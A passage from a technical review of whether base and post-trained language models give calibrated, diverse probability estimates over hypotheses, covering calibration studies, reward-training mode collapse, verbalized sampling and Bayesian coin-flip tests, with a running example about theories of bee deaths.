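Their full claim, which is therefore a conjecture, is that a base model should be calibrated on questions like those in its training data if it can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be spread over the groups. It doesn't have to predict which answer is right.

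Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition on five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They sampled each model's answers to grade-school math problems in three styles, then used LoRA to train it to give its grouped answers immediately, at the same frequencies as in the samples. Where this training worked well, the original model was well calibrated. The training worked badly, and calibration was also poor, when the models had reasoned step by step and when the smallest model had answered in full sentences.

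### Results for base and tuned models

The main experiments consist of over 650 evaluations on four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school math), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition math), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models). The models have between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and come mainly from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. (The paper's text has "Gemini" instead of "Gemma", but its list of models includes only Gemma.) Each prompt had five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for math, after step-by-step reasoning.

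Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether they used a phrase or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with size. Large base models are still preferable as sources of priors because they have learned more, so they get more answers right and their calibrated probabilities carry more information.

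Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The base version of Qwen3 8B had a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.03 when it answered competition math problems directly. The tuned version's error was 0.51 when it answered in sentences and 0.95 when it answered in a word or phrase. An error of 0.95 means that the model gave the same answer almost every time and was almost always wrong. Formatting may partly explain such an extreme error, because Qwen models often started reasoning when prompted for a short answer, and the researchers discarded those replies.

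Sampling a chatbot many times may not reveal any doubt about a false answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined false answers that tuned models had given with a confidence of at least 0.95. When each question was asked ten more times at a temperature of 0.7, the model kept giving the same false answer in 68% of cases.

A well-calibrated model's confidence on a particular question can still depend on the wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared six answers to one phrasing of a question with one answer to each of six paraphrases. Spreading the samples over paraphrases made the model's uncertainty a better guide to its errors without reducing its accuracy. The theorem allows confidence to vary with wording because it concerns averages over many questions. A model could give a theory 0.90 under one wording and 0.50 under another and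 still be calibrated overall. Someone who wants a prior for a single theory should therefore average over several wordings.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Letting a base model reason before it answers usually makes it more accurate at math, but also makes it poorly calibrated. On competition math, the calibration error of the Qwen3 8B base model rose to 0.20 when it reasoned first. The difficulty of the problems can't explain this, since the model was well calibrated on the same dataset when it answered immediately.

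Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted this. Their explanation requires a model to adjust its probabilities from the first token, but a model that needs several steps to solve a problem usually can't predict its answer before working through them.

More surprisingly, base models that reasoned were underconfident. Suppose a model works through a problem 50 times, getting the right answer 30 times and many different wrong answers the other 20. The right answer forms the largest group, so the model's semantic confidence is 0.60. If this happens on nearly every problem, the largest group is right almost 100% of the time, but the model's average confidence is only about 60%. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on grade-school math, but overconfident on competition math.

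The same correction may not work for theories. Slips in arithmetic lead to many different wrong answers, but arguments about what is killing the bees may all be wrong in the same way, for instance by favoring the explanation that newspapers mention most. A 60% majority would then not be evidence that the answer is nearly certain.

A different measure of confidence can show overconfidence instead of underconfidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) measured the probability of the final answer token after a model had written out its reasoning. In 64 samples per question, on tests of common sense and content moderation, this probability was almost always close to 1, whether the answer was right or wrong. By that point the reasoning already contained an answer, and the model only had to copy it. If 30 chains of reasoning end in one answer and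 20 in others, each chain may still give its own answer a probability of 0.99. Getting a usable prior from a model that reasons therefore requires comparing the answers from many separate chains.

### Reasoning models trained on checkable answers

The models in that test had not yet gone through the researchers' own reinforcement learning. Today's reasoning models get a lot of reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that the reward in this training contains no information about how confident the model should be, and that the resulting models are systematically overconfident.

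For example, suppose that, given what a model has learned, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. The model minimizes its expected cross-entropy loss by giving A a probability of 0.60. Suppose instead that it earns a reward of 1 for each right answer. If it gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always gives A, its average reward is 0.60. Training on this reward therefore pushes A's probability towards 1, even though A is no more likely to be right.

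Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that this conflict is fundamental because the gradient that raises accuracy opposes the one that reduces calibration error, so adding a calibration term to the same objective doesn't fully solve the problem. Asking reasoning models to state their confidence in words also leads to overconfidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the models start out using a narrow range of confidence values, which makes better values harder to learn in later training.

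However, reinforcement learning doesn't destroy all the information in a model's confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one tuned model, Qwen2.5 7B, on the same set of math problems. They trained one copy by SFT on a larger model's correct solutions, another by reinforcement learning, and a third by distillation, with the larger model guiding each token of the copy's own attempts.

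Li and colleagues measured each model's confidence before it started reasoning by how concentrated its probabilities for the first token were. They calculated the chance that a model was more confident on a problem it went on to solve than on one it failed. Guessing would give 0.50. The original model scored 0.59, the SFT copy 0.53 and the distilled copy 0.64. The copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.32, which means it tended to be more confident at the start of problems it would get wrong. It may have learned a stock opening whose probability has little to do with the problem.

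The results were very different once the models had finished reasoning. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a vote among either all of them or only the most confident tenth. Restricting the vote to the most confident tenth raised the reinforcement-learning copy's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% but lowered the SFT copy's from 59.8% to 54.4%.

So the confidence of a model trained by reinforcement learning can help rank its finished arguments. But ranking isn't enough for a prior, because Bayes's rule needs the actual probabilities, and a model can rank its answers well while being far too confident in all of them. Li and colleagues also started from a model that was already tuned, so their results don't show how the copies compare with a base model.

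### Which training stage does the damage

If cross-entropy loss keeps a model calibrated, SFT should do fairly little harm to calibration, since it uses the same loss as pretraining. DPO and reinforcement learning use different objectives. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain that the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer widens, so training can always reduce the loss by making the model more certain.

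Of the three Mistral 7B models that Nakkiran and colleagues compared, only the DPO version was badly calibrated, which fits this account. Xie and colleagues ran a more controlled test on Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained copies of it on identical data with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. SFT lowered the average ECE over seven benchmarks from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable. However, the training data came from the same seven tasks as the tests, which is the most favorable case for SFT.

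Results for OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the Olmo family, suggest the opposite. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) plots its calibration on TriviaQA after each tuning stage and finds that every tuned checkpoint was worse calibrated than the base model. The ECE was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. When the base model scored the final model's answers, its ECE was only 0.027. If the base model's ECE on its own answers is similar, SFT caused almost three-quarters of the total increase. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues (2023), who attributed the loss of calibration to instruction tuning.

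Huang and colleagues followed another model through the same stages, from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to Tülu 3, an assistant with openly released checkpoints. They asked it 22,267 factual questions at each stage and counted the answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last column below shows the share of these confident answers that were wrong.

| Checkpoint | Confident and right (% of questions) | Confident and wrong (% of questions) | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
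|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5 | 0.3 | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3 | 1.2 | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3 | 2.8 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6 | 3.8 | 13% |

The last column is a better guide to calibration than the number of confident errors, which Huang and colleagues emphasize. That number rose almost fourteenfold, from 63 to 852, but this overstates the change because the number of confident right answers also nearly quadrupled. Answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 should be wrong no more than 5% of the time, and only the base model met that standard. SFT and DPO each added about four percentage points to the error rate, and reinforcement learning added another two. The base model's rate is approximate, since another table in the paper gives 38 confident errors for the same model, not 63.

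Some of the disagreement about SFT probably comes from how the researchers measured confidence. Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. SFT teaches a model to phrase answers in a standard way, which makes its tokens more predictable and can raise this average even if the model is no more confident in the content. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping answers by meaning.

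The phrasing can also hide overconfidence. Huang and colleagues tested a Mistral 7B series very similar to the one in the Apple study. With a confidence cutoff of 0.95, the SFT version made only 13 confident errors, compared with 186 for the base model. But the SFT version answered in full sentences of about ten tokens instead of three, and ordinary choices of wording lowered its average confidence. With the cutoff at 0.80, it made 1,473 confident errors and the base model made 1,341. The DPO version made 655 confident errors even at 0.95.

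The data and the amount of training matter too. The theorem is about the loss on the test questions, and training with cross-entropy doesn't guarantee that this loss is low. When a model is trained repeatedly on a small set of examples, its loss on those examples keeps falling while its loss on new questions starts to rise. This would explain why Zhu and colleagues saw calibration get worse with each extra pass. SFT data also consists largely of conversations with an assistant, and a model calibrated on those may not be calibrated on trivia.

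The answer may depend on model size, even within one family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much SFT and DPO each narrowed the range of continuations available to OLMo 2 models when writing stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT narrowed it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT narrowed it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. These figures measure variety, so they don't settle the question about calibration, but they are a reason not to generalize from 7-billion-parameter models.

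No single training stage accounts for the loss of calibration in every model. DPO made calibration worse in all of these comparisons, and reinforcement learning did so in all but the small LoRA experiment by Zhu and colleagues. SFT did a lot of harm in some models and little in others, and it restored calibration in one model when the training data matched the test. An SFT checkpoint may therefore give usable probabilities, but one has to test each checkpoint to know.

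### Why the theorem doesn't reach untested theories

Under the theorem, a model is calibrated on a set of questions if no reweighting can lower its loss on that set. Pretraining is designed to lower the loss on the training text, not on any particular set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore assume that the training text is so large and varied that a base model behaves as if it had trained on each of the test sets. This assumption is reasonable for trivia and school math, because the web contains many such questions followed by correct answers.

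They would not expect it to work for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, where a model can lower its loss by favoring a false answer that people often repeat.

An untested theory is a harder case. Suppose the training text contains years of argument about the bees, but nobody has yet done the decisive survey. If the model gives the pesticide theory 70%, training can only adjust that number to fit how often writers blame pesticides, because no passage records whether the theory is right.

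Old disputes could help in principle, since the text records the outcomes of many of them. A model might learn from these that the favored theory wins, say, 60% of the time. But much of the text about an old dispute was written after it ended, when people already knew who was right. Predicting that text mostly means recalling the outcome, which is little practice for judging a dispute that is still open.

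Theories are also longer than the answers in these experiments. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) studied models' tendency to become more uncertain at each step as they write more text, so that their output drifts away from human writing. They found that errors build up at a similar rate in models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, so a larger base model would not solve the problem. Calibration on short answers, such as the name of a city, is therefore weak evidence of calibration on a theory that takes a page to state.

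Even a perfectly calibrated model would propose many false theories. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that if certain arbitrary facts can't be determined from the training data, a calibrated model must generate false ones at some minimum rate. The proof covers isolated facts of the kind that tend to appear only once in the training text, and theories are more systematic. The result is still a reason not to treat a single sampled theory as the model's best estimate.

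Researchers could also test one part of the explanation on theories, because the test doesn't require an answer key. They could ask a base model many times what is killing the bees, group its answers, and see whether a LoRA-trained copy can learn to predict how often each group comes up. If it can't, there is little reason to expect the model's prior to be calibrated. Even if it can, expecting calibration still means assuming that open disputes are enough like the questions whose answers the model has seen.

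## Mode collapse in sampled hypotheses

Counting how often a model proposes each theory gives a usable prior only if its answers cover the range of theories it has learned about. Post-training tends to make the answers less varied, so a theory that the base model proposes in one answer out of five may almost never appear in the instruction-tuned model's answers.

The mathematics of reward training explains part of this, though measurements on recent models suggest that SFT can do as much damage or more.

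### What reward training aims for

Suppose a reward measures how much people like each of a model's possible outputs. As with rewards for right answers, a model trained only to maximize the average reward ends up giving the top-scoring output every time. Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that this happens even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly.

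Developers often add a KL penalty to prevent this. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the outputs of the new model π. It is zero if the model has not changed. Training then maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, which brings in a constant λ (a Lagrange multiplier). Setting the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero gives

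r(y) − β [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for log π(*y*) and collecting the terms that are the same for every output gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

and therefore

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The new probability is proportional to the old one times the exponential of the reward divided by β.

This has the same form as Bayes's rule, and Korbak argues that we should read it that way, with the base model as the prior and exp(*r*/β) as the evidence. On this reading, a tuned model's probabilities are already a posterior, updated on what raters liked. Using them as a prior for what is killing the bees therefore treats the raters' preferences as evidence about the cause.

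### Three theories about the bees

Suppose a base model blames a pesticide in 50% of its answers, a parasite in 30% and a cold winter in 20%. Raters like the pesticide answer best, so it gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0.5 and 0. The formula gives these probabilities after training:

| Theory | Before training | Reward | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide | 0.5 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.996 |
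| Parasite | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Cold winter | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00002 |

With β = 1, the model still proposes all three theories fairly often. With β = 0.1, the cold-winter theory appears on average about once in 55,000 answers, compared with once in 5 before training.

The penalty for moving away from the base model is too small to prevent this. Dropping the other two theories completely adds a penalty of only β × log 2, or about 0.07, because the base model already gave the pesticide theory half of its probability. It also raises the average reward from 0.65 to 1.

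*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every output the original model could produce keeps a nonzero probability. This guarantee doesn't help much if the probability is tiny, since an output with probability 0.00002 is very unlikely to appear in 100 samples.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) emphasize that the collapse is the correct solution to the problem developers set, so a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably. The odds between two theories change exponentially with the difference in their rewards. When the weight of the KL penalty, β, is 0.001, which they give as an example of a weak penalty, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

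If two outputs earn the same reward, the formula keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues also consider this a problem, because a good answer that was rare in the base model stays rare. They address it by raising the reward of such answers. But someone who wants the base model's prior would want to keep the original ratio.

### When a temperature can restore the old distribution

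A temperature of *T*, which raises probabilities to the power 1/*T*, can undo reward training exactly in one case, when the reward rises in proportion to the log of the old probability. If *r*(*y*) = α log π₀(*y*), plus any constant, the formula becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

In that case, training has only sharpened the old distribution, and sampling at a temperature of 1 + α/β restores it. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, training raises each probability to the power 6 and rescales them to sum to 1, which turns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.952, 0.044 and 0.004. Sampling at a temperature of 6 recovers the original probabilities.

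The rewards in the table approximately follow this rule, since the more probable theories also received higher rewards. A temperature of 12 would change the last column to 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. Something similar may explain why a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF models in 2022.

Now suppose the raters prefer the parasite theory, so that it receives a reward of 1 and the pesticide theory receives 0.5. With β = 0.1, the probability of the parasite theory rises to 0.989 and that of the pesticide theory falls to 0.011. Changing the temperature can't make the pesticide theory the more probable one again, because temperature never changes the order. Undoing the shift would require dividing each probability by exp(*r*/β), but developers of closed models don't publish the rewards *r*.

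Flattening the distribution with temperature is also difficult in practice because sampling software applies the temperature to each token separately. This is the same as applying it to the whole answer when the answer is one letter on an exam, but not when it is a theory that takes a paragraph to state. At a temperature of 12, that paragraph would be gibberish. One could instead sample normally, count how often each theory appears and flatten the counts, but a theory that never appeared would still have a count of zero.

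### What the reward favors

How much adjusting the temperature can help therefore depends on whether raters tend to reward answers to which the base model already gave high probability. There is decent evidence that they do. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) attributes mode collapse to a "typicality bias" in which people prefer familiar, easily processed text, so they reward the conventional answer even when a less conventional one is just as good.

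To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, and checked whether the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability also got the higher helpfulness rating. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more probable answer tended to be rated more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than an answer one standard deviation less typical.

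If all the theories are equally good by the raters' other standards, this bias breaks the tie and sharpens the distribution in exactly the way that a temperature can undo. The size of the effect is harder to establish. Putting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For answers of 20 tokens, the exponent is only about 1.3, which would turn probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17. Typicality bias is probably real, but this estimate doesn't show that it is strong enough to cause severe collapse by itself.

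Reward models, which are trained to predict raters' preferences, also favor stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to answers from a reward-model benchmark. When the reward models compared two copies of the same answer, they consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. This mainly explains why chatbots state high confidence. It could also narrow the range of hypotheses they give, if an answer that commits to one hypothesis scores higher than an answer that hedges between three, but Leng and colleagues didn't test that.

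### Collapse when rewards are equal

Some developers now leave out the KL penalty, including the Allen Institute in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3. The formula then no longer applies, and even theories with equal rewards can drift apart. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show how. During training, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes *i* and *j* changes at the rate

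pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

where *p* is an outcome's current probability and *a* is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more probable one grows faster, simply because the model produces it more often and so gets more training on it.

Suppose the pesticide and parasite theories both score 1 and the cold-winter theory scores 0. If their initial probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the pesticide theory starts out 1.7 times as probable as the parasite theory. Under this equation, that ratio grows to about four by the time the cold-winter theory has fallen to 1%, although raters liked the pesticide and parasite theories equally.

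Sinha and colleagues go somewhat too far in saying that their argument doesn't depend on unequal rewards. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and there is no change under their equation. The drift occurs only if at least one outcome earns less than the others, which in practice is always the case. Their remedy, dividing each reward by how often the outcome appears in the current batch, reduced collapse on reasoning and molecule-design tasks.

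A KL penalty may fail to preserve variety in practice even when it should in theory. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports simulations with eight random toy base models, a reward for valid outputs and β = 0.02. On average, 99.6% of the trained models' outputs were valid, but the outputs had lost almost all their variety. Models of the same simple type could have come much closer to the target distribution, though with far fewer valid outputs.

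### How much diversity tuned models lose

The most detailed measurements come from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, math, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers, used a model to convert them to vectors, and measured how far apart they were in meaning. The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the Think version, which reasons before it answers, and 0.11 in the Instruct version, which answers directly. The estimated number of meaningfully different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

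The table shows how much each stage changed the diversity of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

These results are hard to explain by reward training alone. SFT uses no reward, yet it caused most of the diversity loss in both assistants, and the RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT, kept nearly all of their diversity. Reinforcement learning can still reduce diversity substantially where the reward applies directly. On grade-school math, the reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct version.

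Diversity probably fell during SFT because a model learns how varied its training examples are as well as their content. The Think version trained on 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint and trained on answers from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also finds that SFT can raise or lower a model's diversity towards that of its training data, so it doesn't have to cause collapse.

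Larger models may lose more variety when tuned. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labeled each story's genre, location and six other features. Variety increased with model size among the base models but decreased with size among the tuned ones. They also found that training on more SFT examples reduced variety further. If this also holds for hypotheses, the largest tuned models will produce the narrowest range of them, despite having learned the most.

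The loss of variety in meaning is easy to miss, because a hundred differently worded answers about the bees may all contain the same theory. In the Think version's stories, the variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost diversity is harmless because the missing answers were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues checked this on tasks with known answers. When they looked only at correct answers, 83% of the decline remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. Nobody can make this correction for rival theories without knowing which are correct. The Think version lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of questions about contested topics that is probably the closest of the 15 tasks to a scientific dispute.

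### Asking for several theories with probabilities

The simplest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. In Verbalized Sampling, Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask the model for, say, five answers with their probabilities. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. Asked for a joke about coffee, it would tell one particular joke, but asked for five, it would give a varied list, because that is the most typical reply to such a request.

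In a test on Tülu 3 70B, the diversity score with ordinary prompts fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, the score after DPO was about 15%, two-thirds of the base model's level. Much of the variety was therefore still in the model, although ordinary prompts no longer brought it out.

In a test more relevant to priors, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for all possible answers to "Name a US state", each with its probability, and compared these probabilities with how often each state appears as an answer in a large collection of web text. The KL divergence from the web frequencies was 0.14, compared with 0.54 when they asked for one state 50 times and 0.44 when they asked for a plain list and weighted every state equally.

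This is encouraging for anyone who wants to recover what a closed model learned in pretraining. But the numbers matched how often people mention each state, so applying the same method to theories might recover only their popularity.

It is also unclear how much asking for probabilities adds. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, up to 100 answers from Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the valid ones with probabilities and 92.4% without. GPT-4o covered 87.2% with probabilities and 92.8% without. A plain list therefore seems to work about as well for finding theories, and the probabilities matter only if one intends to use them as weights. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several varied stories at once helped, but didn't bring tuned models up to the level of base models.

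### Collapse is different from overconfidence

Mode collapse is a lack of variety in a model's answers, while overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. A model can have either problem without the other. If every sampled answer gives the same cause for the bees' deaths, and that cause is always right, the model has collapsed but isn't overconfident. If ten samples give ten different causes, each with a stated probability of 90%, the model is badly overconfident even though its answers vary.

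Mode collapse and overconfidence are easy to confuse when a hypothesis's share of the samples is used as the model's confidence in it. Collapse then raises the measured confidence, and the model is overconfident if its accuracy doesn't rise too. When a question has many valid answers, such as "Name a US state", collapse doesn't affect accuracy.

Leng and colleagues found that, on a test of common sense, models trained with SFT stated confidence scores ranging from 0 to 10, while those with further preference training stated mostly high ones. A prior needs both the right hypotheses and the right weights. Better confidence scores would correct the weights of the hypotheses a model proposes, but they wouldn't add a missing one. Asking for a longer list could add it without making the scores more reliable.

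### Weighting hypotheses that a model has written

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) uses a language model for Bayesian inference over hypotheses written in plain language. The method keeps ten hypotheses, called particles, at a time. A particle might be "the label is 1 if the digits add up to an even number". The model applies each hypothesis to a batch of examples, and its predictions determine the hypothesis's likelihood. In classification tasks, each right prediction multiplies the likelihood by 0.95 and each wrong one by 0.05.

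In one version of the method, the model revises each hypothesis in light of its errors. The method always accepts a revision that fits the batch at least as well, and accepts a worse one with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods. The other version weights the hypotheses by fit, replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones, and has the model vary the copies. The final prediction is an average or a vote over all ten hypotheses.

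The prior is the model's own distribution over hypotheses. Zhang, Lian and Li sample from it but never compute the probability of a hypothesis, which they call intractable. The probability of one wording is easy to compute with an open model, but the same hypothesis can be worded in countless ways, and its prior probability is the sum over all of them. Sampling avoids this sum and also works with closed models.

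As a result, the prior term drops out of the full Bayesian acceptance rule, and the prior affects the outcome only through which hypotheses the model writes. Even the first ten aren't pure samples from the prior, because the researchers show the model a batch of data before it writes them and vary the temperature to get more variety.

Zhang, Lian and Li describe the prior as the model's "pretraining distribution", but they used only Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a tuned model, so their samples come from the distribution after post-training. In the story test by Springer and colleagues, larger Llama 3 models produced less variety under ordinary prompts, and the tuned 70B model was the largest of them.

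This matters because weighting can only choose among hypotheses the model has generated. If the true rule has a prior of 0.2, ten independent draws will miss it 11% of the time. If reward training with β = 1 has lowered that prior to 0.10, they will miss it 36% of the time, and if the prior is 0.00002, they will almost always miss it.

A method that scored every hypothesis could recover from such a low prior. If the true rule gets five more examples right than its rivals, its likelihood is about 2.5 million (19⁵) times theirs, which would raise a prior of 0.00002 to a posterior of 0.98. But if a method scores only ten hypotheses and the true rule isn't among them, the rule's posterior is zero however much data comes in.

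The method can add hypotheses later, since it repeatedly gives the model the failed predictions and samples revisions. A rule that was very unlikely at the start may become an obvious guess after a few failures. But every revision comes from the same tuned model, so a hypothesis that it rarely generates even when given the errors will probably stay missing.

The experiments don't test this weakness much, because the hidden rules were simple enough for the model to find. In the even-sum task, the weighted version reached 100% accuracy in all three runs. Five runs of an older method without weights, combined by a simple vote, averaged 67%, even though the best of the five always reached 100%. The right rule was therefore already among the candidates, and weighting only had to select it. A harder test would run the method with both the base and tuned models, using a rule that the base model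 proposes occasionally and the tuned model almost never does.

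## Learning hidden rules and biased coins from examples

A model's prior is only useful if the model updates it on evidence. A model that gives the pesticide theory a probability of 0.98 before the survey and 0.98 after it, whatever the survey finds, doesn't help researchers choose between the theories. Updating is hard to test on real theories because nobody knows the right posterior. For coins and simple number rules, researchers can calculate the right posterior with a few lines of arithmetic, so they can check a model's prior and its updating separately.

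### What models expect of a coin

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, had language models predict coin flips. They gave each model 50 differently worded prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", recorded the probabilities it assigned to "heads" and "tails", and rescaled the two to sum to 1. The models included Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMoE, in base and tuned versions, and the Pythia series of base models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

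Every model, post-trained or not, favored heads before seeing any flips. This bias presumably comes from how people write about coins. Some models don't have a single token for "tails", which suggests that the word is rarer in their training text.

Telling a model the coin's bias helped surprisingly little. When the prompt stated the percentage of flips that land on heads, base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%, whatever the percentage was. Tuned models did slightly better, mainly when the stated percentage was 0% or 100%. This counts in favor of tuned models, because evidence about theories usually comes as a statement, such as the result of a survey of dead hives, and base models might fail to use that too.

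Examples worked much better than descriptions. Just three flips in the prompt clearly improved the predictions of both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. More flips improved them further, but even 100 didn't bring them all the way to the right probability. Size didn't help, and the largest Pythia model generally did worse than the smaller ones. In a similar test with dice, base models gained more from examples than tuned models did.

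### Bad priors and forgotten flips

The standard calculation for a coin treats the prior as a number of imaginary flips. It starts with α heads and β tails, adds each real flip to the matching count, and predicts heads with probability α/(α + β). Suppose a model starts with 7 imaginary heads and 3 tails, so it predicts heads with probability 0.70, and the coin then lands heads in 5 of 20 flips. The model should now predict heads with probability 12/30, or 0.40. If it had started with one head and one tail, the probability would be 6/22, or 0.27. If the coin instead landed heads in 25 of 100 flips, the two probabilities would be 0.29 and 0.25, so the bad prior would hardly matter.

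Gupta and colleagues tested whether models update like this by showing them 100 flips. The first 50 came from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and the last 50 came from one that lands heads 25% of the time. The models' predictions changed much as they should under the calculation, except that recent flips had more influence. Gupta and colleagues therefore multiplied both counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip, and fitted γ to each model. When γ is 1, all flips have equal weight.

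The tuned version had a lower γ than the base model for Llama 3.1 8B (0.47 vs. 0.88) and Gemma 2 2B (0.31 vs. 0.49). For Mistral 7B, the tuned version had a higher γ (0.91 vs. 0.69).

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come mainly from bad priors and less from bad updating. The bias towards heads is clear, but their fitted values suggest that the updating is worse than they say. With a constant γ, the two counts can never add up to much more than 1/(1 − γ), which is about 8 flips for the base Llama and fewer than 2 for the tuned one. The estimate of a coin's bias would therefore stay uncertain, however many flips the model was given. The prior would also soon lose its influence, so later errors would have to come from discounting earlier flips. Some discounting is sensible when the coin changes halfway through, and the models might discount less if the coin's bias stayed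 the same.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 coin flips, one per conversation turn, and after each flip gave a probability for the next. The correct probability of heads, counting one imaginary head and one imaginary tail before the first flip, is (1 + heads)/(2 + flips). After 15 heads in 20 flips, it is 16/22, or about 0.73.

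The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger models were better at telling a 25% coin from a 75% coin, but they often became too confident, with predictions close to 0 or 1 when the right answer was far from either. Training that rewards only right answers could cause this overconfidence, but all seven models were tuned, so the test can't show whether post-training or size was responsible.

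In another of the benchmark's tasks, the model saw a person's film ratings, inferred which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted another rating. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. A model could similarly favor the right theory about the bees and still be wrong about what the next survey will find. In a different task, models judged a social conflict from one party's account. They sided with that person more when they replied during the account than when they only read it.

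### The number game

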